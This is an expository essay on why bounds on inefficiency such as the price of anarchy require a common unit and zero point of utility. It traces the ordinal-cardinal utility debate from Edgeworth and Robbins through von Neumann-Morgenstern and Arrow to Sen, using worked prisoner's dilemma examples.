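# Cardinal and ordinal measurement of social welfare, and why bounds on inefficiency need a common unit and a zero point

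## What a utility number says and what an inefficiency bound claims

An inefficiency bound is a theorem that limits how much worse an outcome can be than the best one available to a group of people. Computer scientists and economists prove such bounds for traffic, auctions and other situations in which people pursue their own interests without central direction. In 2002, Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved a famous bound for drivers who each choose the road that is fastest for themselves. In a large class of road networks, their total driving time is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total.

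Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, point out that that fraction depends heavily on its units. A minute is the same length for every driver, and zero minutes on the road is a sensible zero point. When a district assigns pupils to schools or a town elects a mayor, the outcomes aren't measured in minutes. They differ in how well people like them, which economists record as utility numbers. For settings such as matching and voting, Gonczarowski and Segev find it unclear how to state an economically meaningful bound. The first difficulty is that a utility number contains little information.

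### Preferences and rankings

A preference is one person's comparison of two outcomes. Ana may prefer x to y, prefer y to x, or be indifferent between them. Economists usually assume that a person can compare any two outcomes and that these comparisons never form a cycle. The person can then rank any finite list of outcomes from best to worst, possibly with ties. We can assign numbers to the outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers and tied outcomes get equal ones. Such an assignment is a utility function.

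Suppose Ana ranks a week in the mountains first, a week at the lake second and a week at home third. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 record her ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. The size of the gap between 100 and 2 tells us nothing about Ana, because any other positive gap would record the same ranking. Utility numbers are ordinal when any other numbers in the same order would serve as well.

### Rankings, temperatures and lengths

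Some numbers convey more than an order. The standard classification of measurement scales comes from Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years, without agreeing, whether human sensation could be measured. Stevens replied that measurement takes several forms, distinguished by which changes to the numbers leave a scale as useful as before. Three of his scales matter for utility.

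| Scale | Example | Permitted relabelling of x | A comparison that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any increasing function of x | "Harder than" |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | ax + b, with a positive | "The second rise was twice the first" |
| Ratio | Length | ax, with a positive | "Twice as long" |

Length is in the bottom row because of a physical procedure that Luce and Suppes (1974) describe in *Theory of Measurement*. The measurer picks a unit, say a foot rule, lays copies of it end to end along a beam and counts them. Someone who uses a metre rule will get different numbers, but they will all differ by the same factor. The choice of rule is the only arbitrary step. An ordinary thermometer requires two arbitrary choices, the size of a degree and which temperature to call zero.

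Stevens turned this into a quick test. If adding a constant to all the values loses no information, the scale is not a ratio scale. If squaring or cubing them also loses no information, it is not even an interval scale.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned the underlying idea into a test of meaningfulness. A numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted relabelling of its numbers. Their example is the weather. If yesterday's maximum was 100 degrees Fahrenheit and today's is 110, today's figure is 1.10 times yesterday's. In Celsius the figures are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15. The statement "today's maximum is 1.10 times yesterday's" is therefore true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius. Ratios of temperature differences, however, are the same on both scales. If the maximum goes from 60 to 79 to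 99 degrees Fahrenheit over three days, the first rise is 0.95 of the second whether measured in Fahrenheit or Celsius.

Suppes and Zinnes accept that adding "in Fahrenheit" would make the failed statement true or false, but only as a claim about the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units. No meteorological experiment could show that Fahrenheit was the right choice.

The test applies to whole statements and does not forbid particular operations. Suppose three days have maxima of 1, 2 and 2 degrees. The first two add up to more than the third. If we move the zero up by one degree, the readings become 0, 1 and 1, and the first two add up to exactly the third. Comparing a sum with a single reading is therefore meaningless on an interval scale. But "January's average maximum was higher than February's" passes the test, even though an average contains a sum, because moving the zero shifts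 both averages by the same amount. Suppes and Zinnes allow that their condition may be necessary but not sufficient, so a statement could pass the test and still lack meaning for some other reason, but the necessary condition is already demanding enough for inefficiency bounds.

### Utility from lotteries

Length can be measured by laying objects end to end. Luce and Suppes say that the lack of a suitable way to combine things is a major obstacle to measuring utility, loudness or intelligence as physicists measure length. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern got around this obstacle for utility by introducing chance. They used lotteries, where a lottery is any list of outcomes with a probability for each, including a single outcome with probability 1.

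The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem applies to a person whose preferences over lotteries satisfy three conditions. First, the person can compare any two lotteries, and the preferences never form a cycle. Second, if one lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between. Third, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the person prefers. Under these conditions, there is a utility function for which the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher, where expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Economists call such a function a von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utility.

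The second half of the theorem is about uniqueness. If the expected value of u represents a person's preferences over lotteries, then so does the expected value of au + b for any positive number a and any number b, and the expected value of no other function does. Changing u to au + b is a positive affine transformation, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, so Suppes and Zinnes list cardinal utility with temperature and calendar dates among the interval scales.

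Ana's holidays show how the numbers come about. The unit and the zero are free, so let a week at home have utility 0 and a week in the mountains utility 1. Now offer her a choice between the lake for certain and a lottery that gives the mountains with probability p and home otherwise. If p is close to 1 she takes the lottery, and if it is close to 0 she takes the lake. Somewhere in between she is indifferent. Say this happens at p = 0.6. The lake must then have the same expected utility as the lottery:

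u(lake) = 0.6 × u(mountains) + 0.4 × u(home) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

If the interviewer had assigned 50 to home and 200 to the mountains, the same answer from Ana would have put the lake at 140. The mountains score 1.67 times as much as the lake on the first scale and 1.43 times as much on the second, so that ratio fails the test. But the step from home to the lake is 1.5 times the step from the lake to the mountains on both scales (0.6 against 0.4, and 90 against 60). That comparison is information about Ana that a ranking does not contain.

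Squaring the numbers gives 0, 0.36 and 1, which still rank the three weeks correctly but no longer represent Ana's preferences over gambles. A fair coin toss between the mountains and home has expected utility 0.5 on either set of numbers. Ana prefers the lake to the toss, since 0.6 is more than 0.5, but a prediction based on the squared numbers would be that she prefers the toss, since 0.36 is less than 0.5.

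The lottery question does not quite show that the 0.6 is the amount of enjoyment Ana would get from the lake. If she is indifferent between 40 euros for certain and an even chance of 100 euros or nothing, her utility for 40 euros lies halfway between her utilities for nothing and for 100. This may reflect a dislike of risk as much as how she enjoys money. The textbook *Game Theory* (2013) treats the vNM utility function as expressing a player's attitude toward risk.

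The vocabulary can also mislead, because "cardinal" and "ordinal" can both fit the same theorem. Many economists call vNM utility cardinal because its differences are comparable for one person. Gonczarowski and Segev call the preferences behind it ordinal, arguing that any utility representation of them captures only an order over lotteries.

### A small game and the price of anarchy

In economics, a game is a situation in which each person's outcome depends on what everyone involved does. In the following game, two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

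| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), writers usually credit its discovery to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in early 1950. If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row does better by defecting either way, and so does Column.

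Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices that neither player has a reason to abandon alone. Both players would do better under mutual cooperation. This reasoning uses only the order of each player's payoffs and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, does not compare Row's payoffs with Column's. The dilemma thus passes the meaningfulness test even when the numbers are ordinal.

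An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other available outcome, lotteries included, makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Every cell except mutual defection meets this condition. A lone defector already has the highest payoff in the table, so any change would make that player worse off. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, more than the expected 2.5 each would get from a coin toss between the two cells with a lone defector. We cannot use Pareto efficiency to choose among these three cells or to measure how bad mutual defection is.

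That requires a social welfare function, a rule that combines individual utilities into one number for society. The most common rule adds them up. Mutual cooperation then has welfare 6, each lopsided outcome 5, and mutual defection 2.

In 1999 two computer scientists proposed a measure built on comparisons of this kind. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, wanted to know how much performance a network such as the internet loses because its users act selfishly and nobody coordinates them. Earlier research had compared the best possible result with the best equilibrium. They took the worst equilibrium instead, since players without a coordinator may land in any of them, and divided its cost by the lowest possible cost. They called the result the coordination ratio. The name that stuck, price of anarchy, appears in the later journal version, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou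 (2009), in *Worst-case equilibria*. For costs and for welfare the formulas are:

price of anarchy (costs) = highest cost at any equilibrium ÷ lowest cost of any outcome

price of anarchy (welfare) = highest welfare of any outcome ÷ lowest welfare at any equilibrium

Written this way, the price of anarchy is never below 1, and it equals 1 when even the worst equilibrium is as good as the best available outcome. Some authors invert the welfare fraction. The figure of 0.86 that Gonczarowski and Segev quote for a common type of auction is inverted in this way, and corresponds to a price of anarchy of about 1.16.

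The smallest case in the 1999 paper has two users, each with one unit of traffic, and two identical links. The cost is the expected load on the busier link. If each user picks a link by tossing a fair coin, neither can gain by changing strategy. The busier link then carries 2 units half the time and 1 unit otherwise, so the cost is 3/2. With one user on each link, the cost is 1. That arrangement is also an equilibrium, so a measure based on the best equilibrium would show no loss. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that the ratio of equilibrium cost to minimum cost on two identical links never exceeds 3/2, however many users there are and however much traffic each one sends. Only this result is an inefficiency bound, because it covers a whole class of games rather than a single example.

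The game between Row and Column has one equilibrium, so it is also the worst one. Its welfare is 2 and the best possible welfare is 6, so the price of anarchy is 6 ÷ 2 = 3.

If the payoffs were thousands of euros, this 3 would mean that the players leave with a third of the money they could have had between them. If the payoffs are vNM utilities instead, Row's four numbers record that Row is indifferent between mutual cooperation and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of being the lone defector and a 40 per cent chance of being the lone cooperator. They also record that Row is indifferent between mutual defection and the same lottery with chances of 20 and 80 per cent. Column's numbers record the corresponding facts about Column. By the uniqueness theorem, many other tables record exactly these facts, and the price of anarchy, as Gonczarowski and Segev note, depends on which vNM utility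 function one chooses for each player. It is therefore unclear what the 3 measures.

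## Why welfare economists came to treat utility as ordinal

In the 1880s, utility meant an amount of satisfaction, so a price of anarchy of 3 would have meant that Row and Column together end up with a third of the satisfaction they could have had. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Edgeworth took it as an axiom that the smallest increase in pleasure anyone can notice is the same size for everybody. An observer could in principle use that increase as a unit to add up the pleasures of a whole population.

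Arthur Pigou based policy on sums of this kind. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he argued that moving income from rich to poor would usually raise total satisfaction, since an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many. He thought the rich would lose even less than this suggests, because much of their satisfaction comes from their relative position, which would stay the same if all large incomes fell together. But he conceded that his case would be doubtful if the rich were by nature better at turning income into satisfaction.

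William Stanley Jevons had raised a more general form of this doubt in the 1870s, in a passage that Levy and Peart (2016) quote at the start of *The Inscrutability of the Mind*. He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times as susceptible as another, but if it were more susceptible to everything in the same proportion, nobody could ever discover the difference.

### Demand without amounts of satisfaction

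Economists first gave up measurable utility in the theory of demand, where they found they did not need it. Vilfredo Pareto took the decisive step in the early 1900s, and Hicks and Allen (1934) put his proof into words in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*. A person's utilities determine how they rank baskets of goods, but many different sets of utilities give the same ranking. Five baskets in ascending order of preference could have the utilities 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, or 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, and the person would make the same purchases in each case. The steps between neighbouring baskets are equal in the first series, growing in the second and irregular in the third. What people buy therefore cannot confirm Pigou's premise that each extra pound adds less utility than the one before.

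Hicks and Allen rebuilt demand theory on the marginal rate of substitution, the amount of one good that would just make up for losing a little of another. Suppose Ana's current basket has utility 10, and small additions of bread and cheese raise this at rates of 6 per loaf and 2 per cheese. At the margin, she would want three cheeses for a loaf. Squaring all her utilities multiplies both rates by 20, to 120 and 40, and she still wants three cheeses for a loaf. To predict her shopping, an economist needs to know this rate, which in equilibrium equals the ratio of the two prices.

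Economists had to give up some older ideas when they adopted ordinal utility. They had called two goods complementary if having more of one raised the marginal utility of the other, but whether two goods met that definition now depended on which numbering was used. Edgeworth had raised a larger problem, which was that some theories of public finance relied on measurable utility, and he took this as a reason to keep it. Hicks, who wrote this half of the joint work, replied that such theories could be reintroduced later as special cases by adding an ethical postulate.

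### From demand to welfare

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), Lionel Robbins also rejected comparisons of satisfaction between people as part of economics as a science. He argued that people cannot learn the size of each other's satisfactions through introspection, so they cannot check a claim about whose satisfaction is greater.

Six years later, Robbins (1938), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, explained how he had reached this view. He recalled a story about a Brahmin who was told that every person's happiness should count equally and replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he could think of no scientific demonstration that would refute him. He also described his own politics as a provisional utilitarianism and thought the dispute mattered little in practice. Later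 economists often dismissed interpersonal comparisons as meaningless, but Robbins did not, as noted by Mises Wire, a publication that itself advocates banning them from welfare economics.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman reached a similar conclusion without relying on the privacy of minds. According to *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, a summary of his argument, a pure ranking has only three kinds of position we could match between people: the top, the bottom and everything in between. A commitment to fairness would not help us compare two people who are both somewhere in between.

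*Values in Economic Science*, a study of Robbins's influence, dates the profession's turn in his direction to 1939. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) compared the economist's task to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers, all built on different principles. Combining the readings would require giving each thermometer a weight, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer any set of weights, including equal ones. He also complained that Marshall and Pigou ignored the difference between a rich person's pound and a poor person's when they added up their totals, although their own principles seemed to require them to consider it.

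By mid-century, welfare economists had become more firmly committed to treating utility as ordinal. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, blames logical positivism, the philosophical movement whose members held that a statement has meaning only if observation can verify it. Paul Samuelson applied a similar standard in 1947, calling any assumption meaningless unless it restricts the possible data. In a eulogy for Dennis Robertson, a defender of cardinal utility, Samuelson joked that Robertson could almost make one believe in "such absurd things".

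Kenneth Arrow made the ordinal view part of the framework of social choice. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), he assumed that utility is not measurable "in any sense relevant to welfare economics". In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), he also claimed that comparisons of utility between people have no meaning. His social welfare function is a rule that combines individuals' rankings of social states into a ranking for society. He proved that no such rule satisfies all of a short list of plausible conditions.

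Even a rule that satisfied Arrow's conditions would not have yielded an inefficiency bound. Arrow noted that he did not need social welfare to be measurable, because a ranking is enough to pick the best available state. With a social ranking we can tell that an outcome is not optimal, but in general we cannot tell how far from optimal it is. Gonczarowski and Segev start from this limitation.

### The argument and its premises

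The ordinalist case against measurable utility comes down to a short argument:

1. Economists can learn about a person's utility only from that person's choices.
2. Choices among sure outcomes reveal only an order.
3. Sums and differences of utility therefore have no empirical content.

The restriction to choices is the most questionable part. Pearce asks us to choose between x and y on behalf of five kindergarten children. Four of them prefer x and one prefers y, so x looks better. Then we learn that the four would each get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has a fatal illness and will get treatment only under y. Most of us would then switch to y, even though no child's ranking has changed.

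Pearce anticipates the objection that this is information about the alternatives, not about preferences, so he changes the story. Now the four shrug, say they guess x would be better, and ask to go back to playing. The fifth says that x would plunge her into a deep crisis. Pearce would again lean towards y. I think few readers would refuse to listen to the fifth child because she has stated a preference rather than made a choice. But the example works because the difference is enormous. It is evidence that strength of preference exists, though it helps very little in deciding whether one child's loss is three times another's gain.

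Choices may also be poor evidence of satisfaction. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, Pigou (1951) observed that people sometimes desire things that then fail to satisfy them, and he used "utility" only for the satisfaction. An economist who shares his concept of welfare cannot treat choices as conclusive evidence, even of which of two options satisfies a person more.

The premise about sure outcomes holds up better, with one small exception. Suppose someone ranks w above x, x above y, and y above z. As Pearce notes, the gap between w and z is larger than the gap between x and y on every numbering that fits this ranking, because the first gap contains the second. We can therefore tell from a ranking which of two gaps is larger when one lies inside the other, but not when they lie side by side, such as w to x and y to z.

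The game between Row and Column shows how little this leaves for a bound. Each player ranks being the lone defector first, mutual cooperation second, mutual defection third and being the lone cooperator last. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 record this order, and so do 100, 2, 1 and 0:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 100 |
| **Row defects** | 100, 0 | 1, 1 |

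Defecting is still better for each player whatever the other does, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, and its total welfare is still 2. But the supposedly best outcome has changed from mutual cooperation, with a total of 6, to either outcome with a lone defector, with a total of 100. The price of anarchy has therefore risen from 3 to 100 ÷ 2 = 50.

We can produce any price of anarchy above 1 without changing how the players rank the outcomes. Pick a number r greater than 1 and use the payoffs 0, 1, r and r + 1, which are in the order a prisoner's dilemma requires. Mutual cooperation then has welfare 2r, a lone defection has r + 1, which is less than 2r, and mutual defection has 2. The price of anarchy is 2r/2 = r. So if we know only how the players rank the four outcomes, the statement "the price of anarchy is 3" fails the meaningfulness test.

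This supports the ordinalists' conclusion for anyone who has only rankings of sure outcomes, but there may be more to know about utility than those rankings. Demand theorists could drop cardinal utility because they did not need it, which is a weak reason for dropping it from other subjects. Ng (1997), in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, compares this inference to a demand that he shave off his moustache because he does not need it for eating.

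### Efficiency and compensation

Economists who accepted the ordinal view still wanted to judge policies, and Pareto efficiency was the one standard they could all keep. Hicks made it his definition of an optimal economy, since checking it requires only each person's own ranking. In the game, the same three cells are Pareto efficient whether the payoffs are 0, 1, 3, 5 or 0, 1, 2, 100, as long as we compare only sure outcomes, not lotteries.

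The check for Pareto efficiency gives only a yes or a no. Mutual defection fails it whether cooperation would bring the players a great deal or almost nothing. An outcome that passes may still be a bad one. Gonczarowski and Segev give the example of two roads, with a single driver on one and everybody else crowded onto the other. This can be Pareto efficient, because relieving the crowded road would slow down the lone driver, yet the total driving time can be very high. Hicks himself acknowledged that there are indefinitely many optima, which differ in how they distribute wealth.

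In practice, very few reforms make nobody worse off, because almost any reform changes prices, which hurts either buyers or sellers. To get around this, Nicholas Kaldor proposed in 1939 that we should prefer state x to state y if the people who gain from x could compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. Hicks adopted this test. He regarded payment as a separate question of distribution, on which he expected no general agreement, although he admitted that economic progress without compensation had left many victims.

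Tibor Scitovsky soon found that the test can contradict itself. Take two people who both like food but have different tastes. Ben values a loaf as much as three cheeses, and Cleo values a cheese as much as three loaves. Their village has two plans:

| | Total food | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan x** | 2 loaves, 1 cheese | Cleo gets everything |
| **Plan y** | 1 loaf, 2 cheeses | Ben gets everything |

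If the village moved from plan y to plan x, it could divide the food so that Ben got both loaves and Cleo got the cheese. Ben values two loaves at six cheeses and his share under y at five. Cleo has nothing under y, so she would gain a cheese. Both could gain, so x passes the test against y.

If the village starts from x, it could divide the food from y so that Cleo gets both cheeses, which are worth six loaves to her, while her share under x is worth five. Ben would get a loaf, and under x he has nothing. So y also passes the test against x, and the test favours switching whichever plan the village has. Obvious waste doesn't explain this, because each plan shares out its own food Pareto efficiently. Arrow cited the reversal as a reason to regard the compensation principle as unsatisfactory.

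Requiring that x beat y and that y not beat x would remove this particular contradiction, but the test would still give only a yes or a no. Whatever is left over after everyone has received compensation is measured in cheeses, loaves or pounds. To turn it into an amount of welfare, someone has to decide what a pound is worth to Ben and to Cleo, and the test was designed to avoid that comparison. In the game, nothing is left over to count, because Row and Column have nothing to hand over to each other.

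Arrow thought these standards were inadequate guides to policy, too. If abolishing a tax would allow many redistributions that benefit everyone, society must still choose among them. He also did not see why society should consider only changes that harm nobody, unless it had an ethical reason to treat the status quo as sacred.

### The case for measurable happiness

Ng thinks economists know perfectly well that preferences differ in strength but have persuaded themselves to deny it. You prefer your present situation to the same situation with an ant bite, and you prefer the ant bite to being thrown into a pool of sulphuric acid. If your preferences were purely ordinal, you could not add that the second difference is larger than the first. Ng finds it incredible that anyone believes preferences are so limited.

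Ng's own candidate for utility is net happiness, or enjoyment minus suffering. It is zero when a person is neither enjoying nor suffering, so only the unit is arbitrary, and happiness, like length, can be measured on a ratio scale. The economist Hal Varian asked in a textbook how people could tell that they like one bundle of goods twice as much as another. He considered whether they would run twice as far for it, wait twice as long or gamble for it at twice the odds, and found none of these interpretations compelling. Ng answers that happiness is what he ultimately wants, so liking a bundle twice as much means getting twice as much happiness from it.

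Ng also rejects Robbins's idea that comparisons between people are value judgements. Suppose we say that a policy would help one person more than it would hurt another. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare would take this as a reason for the policy, while someone who wants to minimise it would take it as a reason against. Ng argues that the statement itself is a judgement of fact, though a subjective one. This seems right to me as a point about logic, but Robbins's Brahmin could accept it and insist that the facts are on his side.

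If Ng is right about happiness, Edgeworth's reading of the 3 is possible after all, but happiness is hard to measure. Ng has developed and applied a method based on the smallest differences that people can notice. He admits, though, that measuring and comparing cardinal utility is an order of magnitude harder than finding a ranking, and for practical purposes he mostly recommends money as a substitute. He defends the concept well by pointing out that two containers of different shapes may be hard to compare by eye even though volume is measurable. But bounds on matching or voting could use happiness only if it were part of the model, and the models usually start from preferences.

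### What lotteries add, and what they measure

Von Neumann and Morgenstern based cardinal utility on choices between lotteries, which ordinalists could accept as evidence because they already accepted other choices. Choices between lotteries rule out the relabelling that produced the 50. With the original payoffs, Row would be indifferent between mutual cooperation and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of being the lone defector and a 40 per cent chance of being the lone cooperator. With payoffs of 0, 1, 2 and 100, a 2 per cent chance of being the lone defector would be enough. The two sets of payoffs therefore describe players who would choose differently when offered some of the same gambles.

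Arrow was unimpressed. In a passage from his 1951 book that Pearce quotes, he observed that we could replace the vNM numbers by their squares and describe the same person as maximising the expected square root of the new numbers. Ana's vNM utilities are 0 for home, 0.6 for the lake and 1 for the mountains. These may be the amounts of enjoyment she would get, in which case she maximises expected enjoyment. Or her enjoyment may be 0, 0.36 and 1, in which case she is cautious and maximises the expected square root of enjoyment. She makes the same choices among lotteries either way, but going from home to the lake is a bigger improvement than going from the lake to the mountains in the first case (0.6 against 0.4) and a smaller one in the second (0.36 against 0.64).

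The uniqueness theorem covers only functions whose plain expected value represents the preferences, so it does not settle the matter. Arrow added that basing the distribution of income on vNM utility would make it depend on "the tastes of individuals for gambling", and Samuelson could not see why it should depend on people's aversion to risk. William Baumol doubted that vNM numbers were the subjective utility of the older economists. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1954 that the old and new theories used the word "utility" for two different measurements. The older economists had asked how strongly a person prefers one sure thing to another, while von Neumann and Morgenstern had asked which gambles the person would take.

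Pearce replies that people who maximise expected utility have no separate attitude to risk that could distort the numbers. Suppose John will get 100 dollars if a coin lands tails and some other sum if it lands heads. Raising the tails payment to 150 dollars increases his expected utility by half the difference between u(150) and u(100), whatever heads pays. The increase is therefore the same if heads pays 50, where the change makes his prospects more variable, as it is if heads pays 200, where the change makes them less variable. Someone who was thrilled or terrified by the gamble itself would probably not behave like this, and would violate the vNM conditions. Pearce therefore finds it natural to guess that u measures how much John cares about the money.

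He is right to call it a guess. The cautious Ana satisfies all the vNM conditions and would also pass John's test, because the square root of her enjoyment, rather than the enjoyment itself, adds up across heads and tails. Ng closes this gap by adding the assumption that people cannot notice arbitrarily small differences. From this and axioms no stronger than those of expected utility theory, he derives that vNM utility is the older subjective utility. A person's aversion to income risk would then reveal how quickly extra income loses its value for that person, which is relevant to distribution. But this result depends on the assumption about perception, which choices among lotteries alone cannot establish.

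The game's price of anarchy in satisfaction depends on how satisfaction relates to vNM utility. If the payoffs 0, 1, 3 and 5 are both vNM utilities and amounts of satisfaction, the price of anarchy is 3. If satisfaction is the square of vNM utility, the amounts are 0, 1, 9 and 25. Total satisfaction is then 18 under mutual cooperation, 25 when only one player defects and 2 under mutual defection, so the price of anarchy is 12.5. We can avoid relying on this relationship by defining welfare in terms of vNM utility and making no claim about satisfaction, but then we have to explain why a sum of vNM utilities matters.

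This dispute also causes some of the confusion over the word "cardinal". Pearce recalls that his colleague William Brainard, when asked whether utility was ordinal or cardinal, replied that he always asked himself "cardinal for what purpose?" vNM utility is cardinal for the purpose of comparing the differences that guide one person's gambles. Gonczarowski and Segev want to measure a loss to society, and for that purpose they reserve the word for measures that contain more than an order. Under either usage, Row's and Column's choices don't determine how many of Row's units are worth one of Column's.

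## The arbitrary unit: why separate utilities cannot simply be added

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote about this missing exchange rate in *Games and Decisions* (1957), the basic primer on game theory for about two decades. They say that the free zero of a utility scale is "of no real concern in any of the applications of utility theory", whereas "the arbitrary unit of measurement gives trouble" (p. 33, quoted by Gonczarowski and Segev).

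To see why the zero and the unit differ, suppose society prefers x to y whenever the sum of Row's and Column's utilities is higher at x. The condition is

[u_R(x) − u_R(y)] + [u_C(x) − u_C(y)] > 0

Adding 10 to all of Row's utilities leaves the difference u_R(x) − u_R(y) unchanged. The choice of zero therefore doesn't affect rankings by total utility, though it does affect inefficiency bounds, which are ratios. Multiplying Row's utilities by 10 instead makes that difference ten times as large. If Row prefers x and Column prefers y, a large enough multiplier for Row will give x the higher total, and a small enough positive one will give y the higher total.

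Neither player needs to know the multiplier to play, since each compares only their own payoffs. The multiplier matters once a theory combines the payoffs of several players. Narens and Luce (1983), in *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability*, trace the problem in game theory to von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose theory of coalitions lets players transfer utility to one another. If Row hands over one unit, the theory must specify how many units Column receives.

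### Shared units and separate units

An arbitrary unit causes no problem if everyone shares it. Suppose a town has two road plans. The first gives one driver a 10-minute trip and another a 30-minute trip, and the second gives them trips of 25 and 20 minutes. The totals are 40 and 45 minutes, so the first plan is better, and the second takes 1.125 times as long. In seconds, the totals are 2,400 and 2,700, which give the same ranking and the same ratio.

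Now suppose we mistakenly record the first driver's times in minutes and the second driver's in seconds. The totals become 1,810 and 1,225, so the second plan appears better. We can correct the mistake because we know that a minute has 60 seconds. With vNM utilities, each person's utility has its own unit, and we have no conversion between them.

Osborne (1978), in *Interpersonal Comparisons*, illustrates this with steel rods. We can give each rod one number for its length and another for its weight, and ask which is larger. The answer depends on whether we use centimetres or metres, and grams or kilograms, so the comparison fails the meaningfulness test. Someone who still believed that a rod's length exceeded its weight would have to point to something about the rod itself. Osborne concludes that measurement can only reproduce comparisons that already make sense.

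### Rescaling one player

We can see how much damage a private unit does by multiplying Row's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by a positive number a:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3a, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5a, 0 | a, 1 |

Row still does better by defecting, because 5a is more than 3a and a is more than 0. Row is also still indifferent between mutual cooperation and a 60:40 gamble between lone defection and lone cooperation, since 0.6 × 5a = 3a. We cannot infer a from any choice Row could make, in this game or among lotteries over its outcomes.

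Total welfare is now 3a + 3 under mutual cooperation, 5a if only Row defects, 5 if only Column defects, and a + 1 at the equilibrium. Mutual cooperation has the highest total when a is between 2/3 and 1.5, so the price of anarchy in that range is 3(a + 1)/(a + 1) = 3. Above 1.5, the total is highest when only Row defects, and the price of anarchy is 5a/(a + 1). Below 2/3, it is highest when only Column defects, and the price of anarchy is 5/(a + 1).

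| a | Best outcome by total utility | Highest total | Total at equilibrium | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Only Column defects | 5 | 4/3 | 3.75 |
| 1 | Both cooperate | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Only Row defects | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 9 | Only Row defects | 45 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 99 | Only Row defects | 495 | 100 | 4.95 |

As *a* grows, the price of anarchy approaches 5 without reaching it. The same happens as *a* shrinks towards zero, which amounts to enlarging Column's unit.

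Information from lotteries therefore narrows the range of possible values for the price of anarchy. With rankings alone, we could obtain any value above 1, but with vNM utilities and the zeros left where they are, it must lie between 3 and 5. It is at least 3 because mutual cooperation gives each player three times their own equilibrium payoff, whatever the units. It is less than 5 because neither player can get more than five times their equilibrium payoff, and they can't both get that much at once.

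Reporting the whole range from 3 to 5 would not be enough, because which outcome is best also depends on a. At a = 1 we would advise both players to cooperate, and at a = 3 we would advise Column to cooperate and Row to defect. A regulator could not work out which outcome to aim for from the players' preferences alone.

### Why cardinal utility does not escape Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem covers only rules based on rankings, so it is natural to hope that a rule with access to vNM utilities could do better. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen showed that this hope fails as long as each person's unit and zero remain separate. His result concerns rules that turn a list of utility functions, one for each person, into a social ranking of at least three outcomes. It imposes four conditions:

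1. The rule works for every possible list of utility functions.
2. If everybody prefers x to y, society prefers x to y.
3. The social ranking of x and y depends only on people's utilities at x and y.
4. The social ranking stays the same if we apply a separate positive affine transformation to each person's utilities.

For a finite group of people, every rule that satisfies these conditions has a dictator, a person whose strict preferences society adopts regardless of what everyone else prefers.

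The proof turns the problem into Arrow's. Suppose each person ranks x and y the same way under two lists of utility functions, u and v, though the sizes of the utility differences may vary greatly between the lists. We need to show that society must also rank x and y the same way under both.

If person i prefers one of the two outcomes, choose

a_i = [v_i(x) − v_i(y)] / [u_i(x) − u_i(y)]

b_i = v_i(x) − a_i u_i(x)

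The number a_i is positive because the two differences have the same sign. If the person is indifferent, let a_i be 1 and use the same formula for b_i. In either case, a_i u_i + b_i equals v_i(x) at x and v_i(y) at y.

Replacing each u_i by a_i u_i + b_i leaves the social ranking the same as under u, by condition 4. The new utilities agree with v at x and at y, so by condition 3 the social ranking of these two outcomes is also the same as under v. Society's ranking of x and y therefore depends only on who prefers which. This holds for every pair, so the rule uses only people's rankings, and by Arrow's theorem there is a dictator.

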